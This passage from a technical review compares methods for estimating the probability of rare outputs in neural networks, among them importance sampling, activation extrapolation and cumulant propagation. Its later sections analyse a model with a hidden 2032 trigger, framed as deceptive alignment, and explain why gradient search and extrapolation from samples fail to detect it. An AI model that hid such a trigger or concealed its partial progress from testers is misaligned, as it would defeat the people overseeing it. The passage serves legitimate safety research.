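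6. Move every point through 900 small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the new scores until the level reaches 0. The estimate is the product of all the recorded fractions.

With the level at the 60th percentile, about 40 per cent of the points survive each round. Multiplying the surviving fractions from 22 rounds gives about 1.8 in a billion.

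Copying in step 5 leaves many identical points, and step 6 has to spread them out again. Without it, the method would never find a score higher than the best one in its starting sample. The steps follow the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From a whitened activation u it proposes

u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The algorithm then accepts or rejects u′ by a rule like the one in MHIS, so that the points settle into the fitted distribution restricted to the region above the current level. During the first 126 steps of each round it adjusts h until it accepts about 57 per cent of proposals, a rate that theory recommends for problems with many dimensions.

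The gradient here is that of the fitted density, and it pulls points back towards typical activations. Unlike the gradients in ITGIS and MHIS, it contains no information about the target token. The points move towards the target only because the rising levels discard those with low scores. On the tuning tokens, replacing the guided steps with unguided ones roughly doubled the loss, even with twice as many steps.

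The method would be unbiased if the fitted distribution were correct and the random steps mixed the points perfectly. Both conditions can fail, and a continuous distribution can put probability on activations that no string of tokens produces. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that GA-AMLS also makes independence assumptions. QLD treats two parts of the activation as independent, but it takes the 511-dimensional part unchanged from real inputs, which preserves any dependencies among those dimensions. By default, GA-AMLS treats all 512 whitened coordinates as independent. That assumption is stronger in this sense, but it is an explicit formula that one can replace.

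### How heavy the tails are

The probability that the fitted distribution assigns to extreme activations mattered a great deal. In a Student-t distribution, the degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. Smaller values make them heavier, and an infinite ν gives a Gaussian. The default is ν = 5. A Student-t variable with this setting exceeds 5 about once in 500 draws, while a standard Gaussian variable does so about once in 3.5 million.

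The pull of the gradient changes in the same way. For a Gaussian, it grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. For a Student-t coordinate with value u, it is (ν + 1)u/(ν + u²), which weakens at large distances. With ν = 5, the pull at u = 10 is about 0.6, compared with 10 for the Gaussian, so points can stay in the tails long enough for the levels to move them further out.

Parulekar and Liu tested different tails in the two-layer model, with 12 target tokens from each of three distributions and one run per token. They counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. The results for hex, the hardest distribution, were as follows.

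| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent coordinates | 92% |
| Student-t, ν = 10, independent coordinates | 50% |
| Student-t, ν = 5, independent coordinates (default) | 8% |
| Student-t, ν = 3, independent coordinates | 0% |
| Student-t, ν = 5, shared tail | 0% |

The last row drops the independence assumption. In the version with a shared tail, the coordinates are still uncorrelated, but when one is extreme, the others are more likely to be extreme too. Whitening can't remove this kind of dependence, and recombination in QLD doesn't account for it.

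With 12 tokens, 92 per cent means 11 failures and 8 per cent means one. The difference between the Gaussian and the default is much too large to be luck. The improvement from the default to either of the rows with zero failures is a difference of one token, so it is only a hint that joint tails matter. On the colon and English distributions, the choice of tail made little difference, and neither the default nor the shared tail produced any failures this large. The test used few tokens, all from one model, and a value of ν that suits hex could cause overestimates elsewhere.

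Two further checks suggest that the fitted distribution is the main source of error. Parulekar and Liu first ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for a token nearly always agreed closely, and variation between runs made up at most 1.2 per cent of the total variance of the error, so a user couldn't detect a bad estimate by rerunning the method. They also measured how long a point's score stays correlated with its earlier values. In the runs they show, the correlation lasted about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps, so the points seem to spread out within each level. However, this check wouldn't reveal a separate region of high scores that none of the points had reached.

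A better description of the activation tails would therefore improve GA-AMLS more than longer runs would. Such a description is hard to find because the sample contains few extreme activations. The value ν = 5 was chosen by trying alternatives on more common tokens, whose true probabilities are easy to measure.

### Computing time

The 2024 comparison gave every method about the same number of model runs. GA-AMLS also starts from 65,536 runs, which it can reuse for every target, but it then makes tens of millions of moves per target, each requiring a new set of 48,262 logits. The table gives the median time per target in the two-layer model.

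| Method | Seconds per target |
|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 |
| ITGIS | 72 |
| MHIS | 132 |
| GA-AMLS | 408 |

The figures for QLD and GA-AMLS leave out the shared computation needed to collect activations. Across the three models, GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and used 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations. It was about 3 to 7 times slower than the importance samplers.

More computing time wouldn't have helped QLD much, since its error levelled off in the longer runs of 2024, but it might have helped the samplers. In the time GA-AMLS takes on the two-layer model, ITGIS could draw more than five times as many inputs and MHIS about three times as many, and a first hit would turn an estimate of zero into a positive one. GA-AMLS therefore beat the samplers on raw estimates in a comparison that also gave it the most computing time.

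## How much of the network each method uses

Importance sampling outperformed activation extrapolation in 2024, but this may not show that one can estimate rare outputs well while knowing little about how a network works inside. It would show this only if importance sampling used less information about the network's internals than activation extrapolation did, and if that difference decided the result. The way the methods work gives reason to doubt both conditions.

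### Grades of structural knowledge

Structural knowledge is information about how a network computes its outputs, beyond what its input-output behaviour shows. The table lists possible sources of this knowledge, roughly from those that provide the least to those that provide the most.

| What the method draws on | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | naive sampling |
| Logits | GLD |
| Gradients | ITGIS, MHIS |
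| Statistics of one layer | QLD, GA-AMLS |
| Dependence within that layer | QLD in part, GA-AMLS with a shared tail |
| A calculation carried through every layer's weights | cumulant propagation, described below |
| An explanation a person can follow | none of the methods tested |

QLD and GA-AMLS appear in two rows. Both measure the mean and covariance of the final activations. QLD also keeps the dependence within the remainder, while GA-AMLS keeps some of that dependence only in its shared-tail version.

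The Alignment Research Center's example of three independent conditions shows what a human-understandable explanation might look like. Nobody had such an explanation for the transformers in these experiments.

### An argument from the 2024 result

The case for thinking that good estimates need little structural knowledge has four premises:

1. The methods that won in 2024 used less structural knowledge than the methods that lost.
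2. The winners were more accurate.
3. The comparison isolates structural knowledge, so no other difference between the methods explains the result.
4. The result carries over to the cases that matter, such as large models and failures nobody has seen.

The second premise holds for the 2024 corrected scores but not for the 2026 raw estimates. The fourth depends on models and events far from the benchmark. The first and third are about the methods themselves, so we can test them by looking at how the methods work.

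Even if all four were true, they would show only that the extra knowledge in QLD didn't help in the way QLD used it. A method that used more knowledge, or used it better, could still beat both samplers.

### Did the winners know less?

An audience member at Hilton's talk asked in what sense QLD was a white-box method, since it seemed to use only the model's outputs. Hilton replied that the methods his team hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more. He added that people usually call ordinary training black-box, even though it uses gradients.

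The samplers arguably had more information than QLD. A gradient depends on every weight in the network and shows how the target logit would respond to inputs that the model hasn't yet seen. QLD uses the last-layer activations of ordinary inputs, but no information about how the earlier layers produced them. The samplers also get more numbers from each input. The network represents each token by a vector of 512 numbers, so the gradient for a 26-token input has 26 × 512, or 13,312, numbers, while QLD gets 512 from the same input.

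However, a tester without access to the weights could get the same kind of information by replacing one token at a time and recording how the target logit changed. This would take about 1.25 million runs for each 26-token input instead of one backward pass, but it would measure the actual effect of each replacement rather than a linear approximation. The backward pass uses the network's structure to save computation, and the samplers use the resulting scores without any record of what individual layers did.

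The same objection applies to QLD. Each logit is a fixed linear combination of the 512 numbers in the final activation, so the full list of 48,262 logits contains everything about the activation that affects the outcome. Hilton called the two "kind of equivalent" for this reason. After whitening, the activation and the logits differ at most by a rotation and by directions that have no effect on the logits. Neither difference changes which activations produce the target token or how far away the nearest of them is. QLD would therefore give the same estimate if it were run on the logits alone.

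If we count the logits as part of the model's output, GLD, ITGIS, MHIS and QLD use no structural knowledge in the strict sense. GA-AMLS uses a little, because it records activations before LayerNorm, and the original size of those activations can't be recovered from the logits. On a looser definition, the samplers use more information about how the network responds to changes, and QLD uses more information about how the network's final activations vary together. The first premise is therefore doubtful on either definition.

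### Variance and bias

Both families of methods rely on a guess about what causes the rare output. For importance sampling, the guess is the distribution it draws inputs from, and for activation extrapolation, it is the distribution fitted to the activations. A wrong guess affects the two differently.

The sampler for the earlier six-token model draws "A" with probability 0.9 at every position. If the one string that triggers the output has a token other than "A" at some positions, the true probability is still one in a million.

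| Positions where the guess is wrong | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Typical result of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34,829 | within 0.4% of the truth |
| 1 | 430 | within 5% |
| 2 | 5 | within about 40% |
| 3 | 0.07 | zero, in 94% of runs |
| 4 | 0.0008 | zero, in 99.9% of runs |

In every row, the average over many runs is one in a million, because the sampler runs the model on each input it draws to check whether it is a hit, and the weights correct exactly for the altered probabilities. A wrong guess increases the estimate's variance from run to run. With three wrong positions, the sampler finds hits no more often than naive sampling does, and with four it finds them 81 times less often.

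Extrapolation has no such correction. Suppose the model outputs the target when two conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. A method that assumes the conditions are independent estimates a probability of one in a million. If the second condition holds for one in 50 of the inputs that meet the first, the true probability is 20 in a million. More samples would make the two measured frequencies more precise, but they would not remove this bias, and the estimate would stay 20 times too low.

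Removing the bias requires detecting that the two conditions are related. Among 65,536 ordinary inputs, about 66 meet the first condition, and only one or two of those meet the second. If each condition were ten times rarer, usually no input in the sample would meet both, so the sample would not reveal the relationship.

In a single run, high variance can look like bias, such as when a sampler almost always misses one of two causes and returns half the true probability. Even so, a positive estimate from importance sampling (ITGIS or MHIS) comes with an input that causes the output, which the tester can run again, while one from activation extrapolation (QLD) may rest entirely on combinations of activations that no input produces.

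Building an accurate importance sampler would also require knowing every important cause of the output, because the sampler has to cover the triggering inputs broadly. Hilton contrasted this with adversarial training, where the concern may be one adversary who finds rare inputs in a particular way. In the 2024 experiments, gradients supplied part of the information about causes, and running the model on each sample kept mistakes in the remaining information from biasing the estimate.

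### What else the comparison changed

The third premise is therefore false as stated. The samplers differed from QLD both in the information they used about the network and in checking every proposed input against the model. Their success may show that checking is valuable when hits are easy enough to find, and may be only weak evidence about the value of structural knowledge.

ITGIS used about 16.8 million model runs for 256 targets, while QLD used 65,536 in total because it reuses its activations across targets. With the same total, ITGIS would have had 256 inputs per target, which is a single batch drawn before it first changes its sampling distribution. Comparing the methods at an equal budget per target suits a developer worried about one failure, but an equal total budget is more relevant to an auditor checking many. More samples probably wouldn't have helped QLD much, since Wu and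 Hilton found that its accuracy levelled off. Still, the importance sampling methods' lead came from using a great deal of computation on each target.

A method's performance depends heavily on how it uses its information. The two samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, both use gradients of the target logit, yet their losses in the four-layer model differed by 0.44, compared with a difference of 0.24 between ITGIS and QLD.

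A better test would keep the estimator fixed and vary only the information it uses about the network, for example by running MHIS with and without gradients. Parulekar and Liu came close to such a test when they gave the fitted distribution in GA-AMLS heavier tails and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs fell sharply, which suggests that describing even one layer better can matter a great deal within activation extrapolation, though the test covered few tokens.

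### Calculating from the weights

QLD and GA-AMLS measure the last layer without using the calculation that produced it. The Alignment Research Center called QLD an "early proof of concept" and hoped for methods that model the activations layer by layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for a simpler kind of network. The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who worked on the 2024 experiments.

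A multilayer perceptron (MLP) repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. The activation function here is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width is the number of entries in the vector. Wu and colleagues draw the weights at random, fix them, and estimate that particular network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it.

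Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The user chooses the highest order K to track. The calculation then goes as follows:

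1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants by the weights W. A mean vector μ becomes Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, calculate the cumulants of its output from those of its input. The method expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a set of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and drops the smaller terms.
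4. Continue to the end of the network and return the estimated mean of the output.

A small network with one hidden layer shows the calculation. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, which compute

z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and z₂ = x₁.

ReLU turns z₁ and z₂ into h₁ and h₂, and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The variance of z₁ is 3² + 4² = 25, and the variance of z₂ is 1. After ReLU, a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. The means of h₁ and h₂ are therefore 1.995 and 0.399, and the mean of the output is 1.995 − 2 × 0.399 = 1.197. This is exact up to rounding, because weighted sums of Gaussian inputs are Gaussian. A sampling estimate from 65,536 inputs would typically be off by about 0.01.

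Approximation begins with a second hidden layer. Suppose the network now applies ReLU to y. The mean of the result depends on the whole distribution of y, and y is not Gaussian, because h₁ and h₂ are never negative. With K = 2, the method treats y as Gaussian anyway and needs its variance:

Var(y) = Var(h₁) + 4 Var(h₂) − 4 Cov(h₁, h₂).

The variances of h₁ and h₂ are 8.52 and 0.34. The method estimates their covariance by multiplying the covariance of z₁ and z₂ by the average slope of ReLU for each neuron. This gives 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, while the correct value is 0.90. The estimated variance of y is then 6.88, and the estimated mean after the second ReLU is 1.75, about 23 per cent above the true mean of 1.42. Most of this error comes from treating y as Gaussian, since using the correct covariance would lower the estimate only to 1.71.

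The approximation improves in wide networks. In the example, y is a sum of only two terms, but each neuron in a random network of width 256 sums 256 terms of similar size, so the sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The covariance between two neurons is also small, typically around 1/√n for width n, so the terms the method drops are even smaller.

A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, and the shortcut used for covariances would leave an error in it that persists as width grows. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such quantities separately, and this calculation is exact when K = 2 and the neurons are Gaussian. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the next order of cumulants. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

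Wu and colleagues trace formulas for passing means and variances through activation functions back to at least 1999. They add an algorithm for cumulants of any order and analyze its accuracy in wide random networks.

### Accuracy and cost

For a network of fixed depth and width n, the mean squared error of cumulant propagation falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Doubling the width divides the error by four when K = 2 and by eight when K = 3. Tracking higher orders takes more computation because the number of cumulants also grows as nᴷ. Compressing the highest-order cumulants reduces the computation by a factor of about n when K is at least 3. Wu and colleagues prove that, with this saving, the method reaches a given small error using about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't strictly apply to ReLU.

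The tests used ReLU networks, with reference values computed from about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times smaller. Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so sampling would need that many times more computation to match them. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

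With eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. Cumulant propagation also performed poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made it worse.

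The method also generally did worse relative to sampling when compute was measured by running time instead of arithmetic operations, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to unoptimised code and expect that better code would remove most of the difference.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues tested low probability estimation by replacing the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold. They used K = 3, which took about as much compute as 5,695 samples.

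Naive sampling with that budget did worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, or roughly 1 in 570,000. It outperformed all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling's limit, around 1 in 57 million. For sufficiently rare events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

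The alternatives separate the benefit of using the weights from the benefit of including the third cumulant. One alternative, similar to GLD, used samples to measure the mean and variance just before the threshold and assumed a Gaussian tail. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights gave about the same accuracy, so knowledge of the earlier layers helped little when only those two quantities were used. Another alternative also measured the third cumulant from samples and did better than the Gaussian one. Cumulant propagation, which calculates the third cumulant from the weights, did better still.

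The last comparison comes close to the test that the 2024 experiments lacked. Both methods extrapolate from the same three cumulants, but one takes them from samples and the other from the weights. Small errors in the third cumulant have large effects in the tail. Even for an exactly Gaussian variable, estimating the skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) from 5,695 samples gives a standard error of about 0.03. For an event with probability around two in a million, an error of that size changes the corrected estimate by about half.

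Calculating the cumulants from the weights therefore took less compute than measuring them by sampling. With enough samples, though, the measured cumulants would become exact, while the calculated ones would keep any error from the approximation. The comparison also leaves out importance sampling, so it doesn't show whether cumulant propagation would outperform a search guided by gradients.

Wu and colleagues encountered the same contrast between bias and variance when they used their estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, following the gradient of a loss calculated by cumulant propagation. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples. They suggest that the errors of random samples partly cancel over many training steps, while a biased estimate can push the network in the same wrong direction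 each time.

### Random weights and trained weights

These results depend on random weights and Gaussian inputs. Language models have trained weights and take discrete tokens, and their attention layers combine information from different positions, which an MLP doesn't do.

Training is probably the hardest of these differences to overcome. Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants, which is safe when they are small. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect the method to work, even for networks with one hidden layer, if the output weights can take any values, because the largest cumulants may then be high-order.

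A method that stops at second order can miss a dependence among as few as three neurons. Suppose the first two are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always their product. Any two of them are independent, so every covariance is zero. The method therefore treats all three as independent and gives the combination +1, +1, −1 a probability of one in eight, although it never occurs. The dependence first appears in the third-order cumulant, which is 1, as large as each neuron's variance. With more neurons, the first order at which the dependence appears can be made arbitrarily high. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such an arrangement, but training may well do so if it is useful.

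Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. Cumulant propagation could then handle the random part, but the description of the structured part would have to come from another source.

### The matching sampling principle

In his talk, Hilton presented a conjecture about what such a description could achieve. The matching sampling principle holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it equally well, provided that someone points out the relevant structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the full statement. For any kind of network there should be an estimator, and for any particular set of weights an explanation, that together meet these conditions:

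- The explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.
- For any N, the estimator takes no more time than running the network on N inputs, up to a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is at most Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. This is the error of naive sampling with N inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

The last condition has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, whereas sampling assumes that unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen. Suppose an estimator computes an output of 1 on each of 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and has no other information suggesting that the average output differs from 0. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to give the same output.

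As a rule of thumb, the Alignment Research Center counts an algorithm as mechanistic if it avoids random sampling. None of the four methods from 2024 meets that test, since GLD and QLD also learn their distributions from samples. Wu and colleagues still describe the 2024 work as covering both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods.

The explanation is a formal object whose only purpose is to let the estimator produce good estimates, and it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. For the 2024 transformers, it could contain tens of millions of numbers. Most interpretability research instead looks for a partial account that people can understand. Hilton likes the definition because it ties an explanation to a useful task and gives a numerical measure of how good the explanation is.

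An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the full version splits the input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value for the first part and has to estimate the average output over the second. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible first part, so it has to contain general information about the network.

One of the Alignment Research Center's examples shows how an explanation could help. A logic circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50 per cent. Sampling would need about 10,000 inputs to detect the difference. If an explanation of the circuit's structure states that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer, including the deviation from 50 per cent that is due to chance.

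For rare events, however, the accuracy condition is weak. An output with a small probability P has a variance of about P, so the allowed squared error is about P/N. An estimate of zero has a squared error of P², which is within the limit whenever P is below 1/N. With the 2024 budget of 65,536 runs, returning zero for every target in the benchmark would satisfy the condition. The Alignment Research Center's hope for rare events therefore also depends on the belief that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured ones. The example of the three independent conditions shows that such gains are possible, but the principle doesn't guarantee them.

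An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. Under a stronger version of the principle, an algorithm observing the training process could build the explanation in about the same time as training takes. The total computation would then be roughly double that of training alone, which the Alignment Research Center considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The estimator wouldn't need to be able to verify the explanation. Its accuracy would be guaranteed on average over the randomness of training.

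The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems, where there is little structure to explain. Besides random MLPs, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random logic formulas, the permanent of a random matrix, and random half-spaces. A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The task is to estimate how often a random point lies in all the half-spaces. The algorithm adds one half-space at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains.

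Estimating how often "tree" has the highest logit has a similar form, because each of the 48,261 other tokens defines a half-space in which "tree" has the higher logit. But training determined those half-spaces, and real activations aren't uniformly distributed or Gaussian. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center listed learned half-spaces among the problems it hadn't solved, and Hilton acknowledged that his team hadn't demonstrated the principle in realistic transformers.

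## Rare outputs that neither search nor ordinary samples reveal

The 2024 experiments could test only outputs common enough to count in a very large random sample. The claim that good estimates need little structural knowledge seems to fail for some outputs that nobody can produce on purpose, such as those that depend on a cryptographic hash or a hidden trigger.

### A model that outputs a hash

SHA-256 is a public function that turns any input into a 256-bit string called its hash. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Searching for an input that produces one particular output would therefore fail, but treating the output as random immediately gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

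Search fails because a partial match doesn't help find a full one. Suppose a sampler scores each input by how many bits of its hash match the target. A random input matches 128 bits on average, and the best of 65,536 matches about 162. But changing one token of that best input produces a hash that looks random again and matches only about 128 bits. ITGIS and MHIS would have nothing to guide them toward the target, so they would return zero.

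The random estimate is more accurate when there are more possible inputs. With 26 tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of 48,262, there are about 10¹²² possible inputs, or roughly 10⁴⁵ per hash. If SHA-256 spreads them as a random function would, every hash has a probability very close to 2⁻²⁵⁶. With six tokens there are only about 10²⁸ inputs, so nearly all of the 10⁷⁷ hashes never occur. The estimate is too high for those and far too low for the few that occur. Averaged over all hashes, it is still exactly right, because their probabilities add up to 1.

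This estimate uses no gradients or activations, but it requires knowing that the network computes SHA-256 and that cryptographers have searched hard for patterns in its outputs without finding a usable one. A sample of 65,536 outputs can't replace that knowledge. In such a sample, each bit would be 1 about half the time and pairs of bits would look unrelated, so presuming independence would give 2⁻²⁵⁶. But other functions would pass the same checks and have very different probabilities.

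Suppose the model first reduces its input to a 40-bit number, with all values equally likely, and then hashes that number. At most 2⁴⁰ hashes (about a trillion) can now occur, each with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰. Someone reading the code would notice this bottleneck at once, but the outputs still look random, and a sample of 65,536 has only a 0.2 per cent chance of containing the same hash twice. For any hash that can occur, the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is too low by a factor of about 10⁶⁵.

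Such a regularity is more likely when some process has selected the function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this with logic formulas that are true when all their clauses are true. Each clause is true if at least one of its three conditions on true-or-false variables is met. A random assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so if the clauses were independent, it would satisfy a 200-clause formula with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². That is the correct average over randomly generated formulas. But if the condition "x₁ is true" appears in every clause, setting x₁ to true satisfies the whole formula, so the probability is at least one half. Training selects a network's weights, and ARC accepts that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate.

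### A trigger of probability 2⁻⁴⁰

The second case, from Hilton's talk, is a model that estimates the current year on every input. It behaves as its developers want if its estimate is earlier than 2032, and does something completely different once its estimate is 2032. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it infers that it is in training or under test. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not trigger the switch, because an intelligent system could spot the inconsistencies.

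A numerical version makes the difficulty clearer. A tester writes a template for a news document and leaves 40 details to chance. Each detail independently looks right for 2032 with probability one half. The model has 40 neurons that check one detail each, and c is the number of checks that succeed. One further neuron, the gate, computes

g = max(0, c − 39).

The gate outputs 1 if all 40 checks succeed and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 raises the target logit far above all the others. A random document triggers the gate with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion, so a sample of 65,536 random documents has about a 1 in 17 million chance of containing a trigger. The best document in such a sample typically passes 33 checks.

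Below 39 checks the gate's output is flat, so the gradient of the target logit gives no direction towards the trigger. The 2024 transformers used GELU, a smooth relative of the function in this gate. GELU's slope isn't exactly zero, but at 33 checks it is about −4 × 10⁻⁸, and because it is negative, it would steer a sampler very slightly away from the trigger.

The search would be easy if each successful check raised the target logit a little. Suppose this led ITGIS to draw each correct detail 90 per cent of the time. All 40 details would then be correct in about 1.5 per cent of samples, or nearly 1,000 hits in a run. Search can therefore find an event this rare if the network's output reveals partial progress, but a system trying to avoid detection has a reason to hide that progress.

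Extrapolating from the final activations doesn't help either. The gate's output is zero on every sampled document, so its measured variance is zero and a fitted distribution has nothing to extrapolate from. QLD also fails, because no recombination of the samples produces a 1. In a real transformer, other features would probably share the gate's direction in the activation, and the fit would give that direction some spread. The estimate might then be positive, but it would reflect the other features.

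One can see this by disarming the model. Raising the gate's threshold from 39 to 40 changes only one number in the weights, but it means the gate can never fire. The armed and disarmed models have the same outputs, gradients and final activations on every document that fails at least one check, so any method that relies only on those quantities will give both models the same estimate, except in about one run in 17 million.

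| Method | Armed model | Disarmed model |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| Naive sampling, ITGIS or MHIS | 0, almost always | 0 |
| Extrapolation from final activations | same as disarmed | same as armed |
| Gaussian fitted to c, plus the threshold | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 independent checks, plus the threshold | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |

The last two rows use the gate's weights. In the last one, the tester learns from the weights that all 40 checks must succeed, measures how often each check succeeds in ordinary samples, and multiplies the frequencies. With 65,536 samples the typical error is about 2.5 per cent. Hilton described an algorithm of this kind for three neurons, one of which checks the president's name. The algorithm would detect that the bad output follows if all three fire together, even if nobody knows an input that makes this happen.

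The estimate of 2⁻⁴⁰ is useful because it distinguishes the armed model from the disarmed one. It does not predict how often the trigger will fire in deployment, since in the real 2032 all 40 details will be right together and the trigger will fire on practically every news document. Wu and Hilton suggest a test distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. They add that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

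ARC argues that such a test doesn't need accurate estimates, because a harmless model would almost never produce something as complex as a catastrophe by chance. But this argument concerns the true probabilities, and the estimator's errors can be much larger than those. In the Gaussian row, for example, the disarmed model's estimated probability is higher than the armed model's true probability.

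### Xu's proposal for tail risk

Mark Xu proposed a way to capture such structure in September 2024, in the Alignment Research Center's theoretical post on tail risk. He treats the model and the catastrophe detector as one long network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method starts with the input distribution and approximates each layer's activation distribution from that of the previous layer. The estimate is the probability of an output of 1 under the final distribution.

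The simplest version models every distribution as Gaussian and passes the means and covariances from layer to layer, like cumulant propagation at second order. A more ambitious version describes each activation as a sum of features, which are fixed directions in activation space with independent random strengths. Interpretability researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. But they train these on samples, which are unlikely to include a catastrophe. Xu would instead learn each layer's features from the previous layer's. The loss would be calculated by formula rather than estimated from samples, so it could in principle reflect events that no sample contains.

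The second version suits the hidden trigger. If its features include the 40 checks, the calculation gives exactly 2⁻⁴⁰ for the armed model and 0 for the disarmed one. Xu gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If the feature for each direction is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰.

However, the proposed loss barely penalises the method for dropping the gate's feature, because the loss is a KL divergence, which averages over inputs. If the fitted distribution makes the gate fire 1,000 times too rarely, the divergence rises by only about 5 × 10⁻¹². Xu recognised this problem and left the design of a loss that would keep such features as a major open question.

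The hash is easier in one respect. A layer-by-layer description would probably fail to capture how the bits depend on the input and end with 256 independent fair bits, which still gives the right answer of 2⁻²⁵⁶. But it would presumably also miss the 40-bit bottleneck, and then the estimate would be as wrong as before.

Xu gives a simpler example of the same flaw, which he credits to Thomas Read. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 1, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer depends on x treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5. If h(x) were a 40-bit hash, the estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰. Xu concludes that one would have to model all the layers together.

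Suppose a function has N possible inputs and is equally likely to output 1 on none of them or on exactly one, and it is infeasible to tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability that a random input produces 1 is 1/(2N). But if a method allows only activations that some real input could produce, its answer must be exact for some distribution of inputs, so it has to return zero unless it has found the input that produces 1. If it allows impossible activations, a network that checks its own calculations for consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. Xu suggests keeping only summary quantities such as means and covariances, without requiring that any single distribution fit them all.

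Xu's framework might therefore handle an isolated hash or a readable trigger, but he considered it "fundamentally flawed" as a general method and presented it mainly because it is easy to explain.

### Training the estimate down

Wu and Hilton want estimates partly so that developers can train a model to lower them. An importance sampling estimate is an average over the inputs that caused the output, so lowering it through training means changing the model's behaviour on those inputs, which is essentially adversarial training. Conversely, any method of finding bad inputs can become an importance sampler if one can compute the weights. For the armed model, the samplers find no inputs that cause the output, so the estimate is already zero and there are no inputs to train on.

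An extrapolated estimate could still guide training. With the Gaussian fit to c, raising the gate's threshold from 39 to 40 lowers the estimate about sevenfold. Gradient descent on that estimate would raise the threshold and disarm the model, even though nobody had found a document that triggers it. This is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation after it performed worse than importance sampling. QLD would need changes before it could be used this way, because its estimate is a count of combinations and doesn't vary smoothly with the weights.

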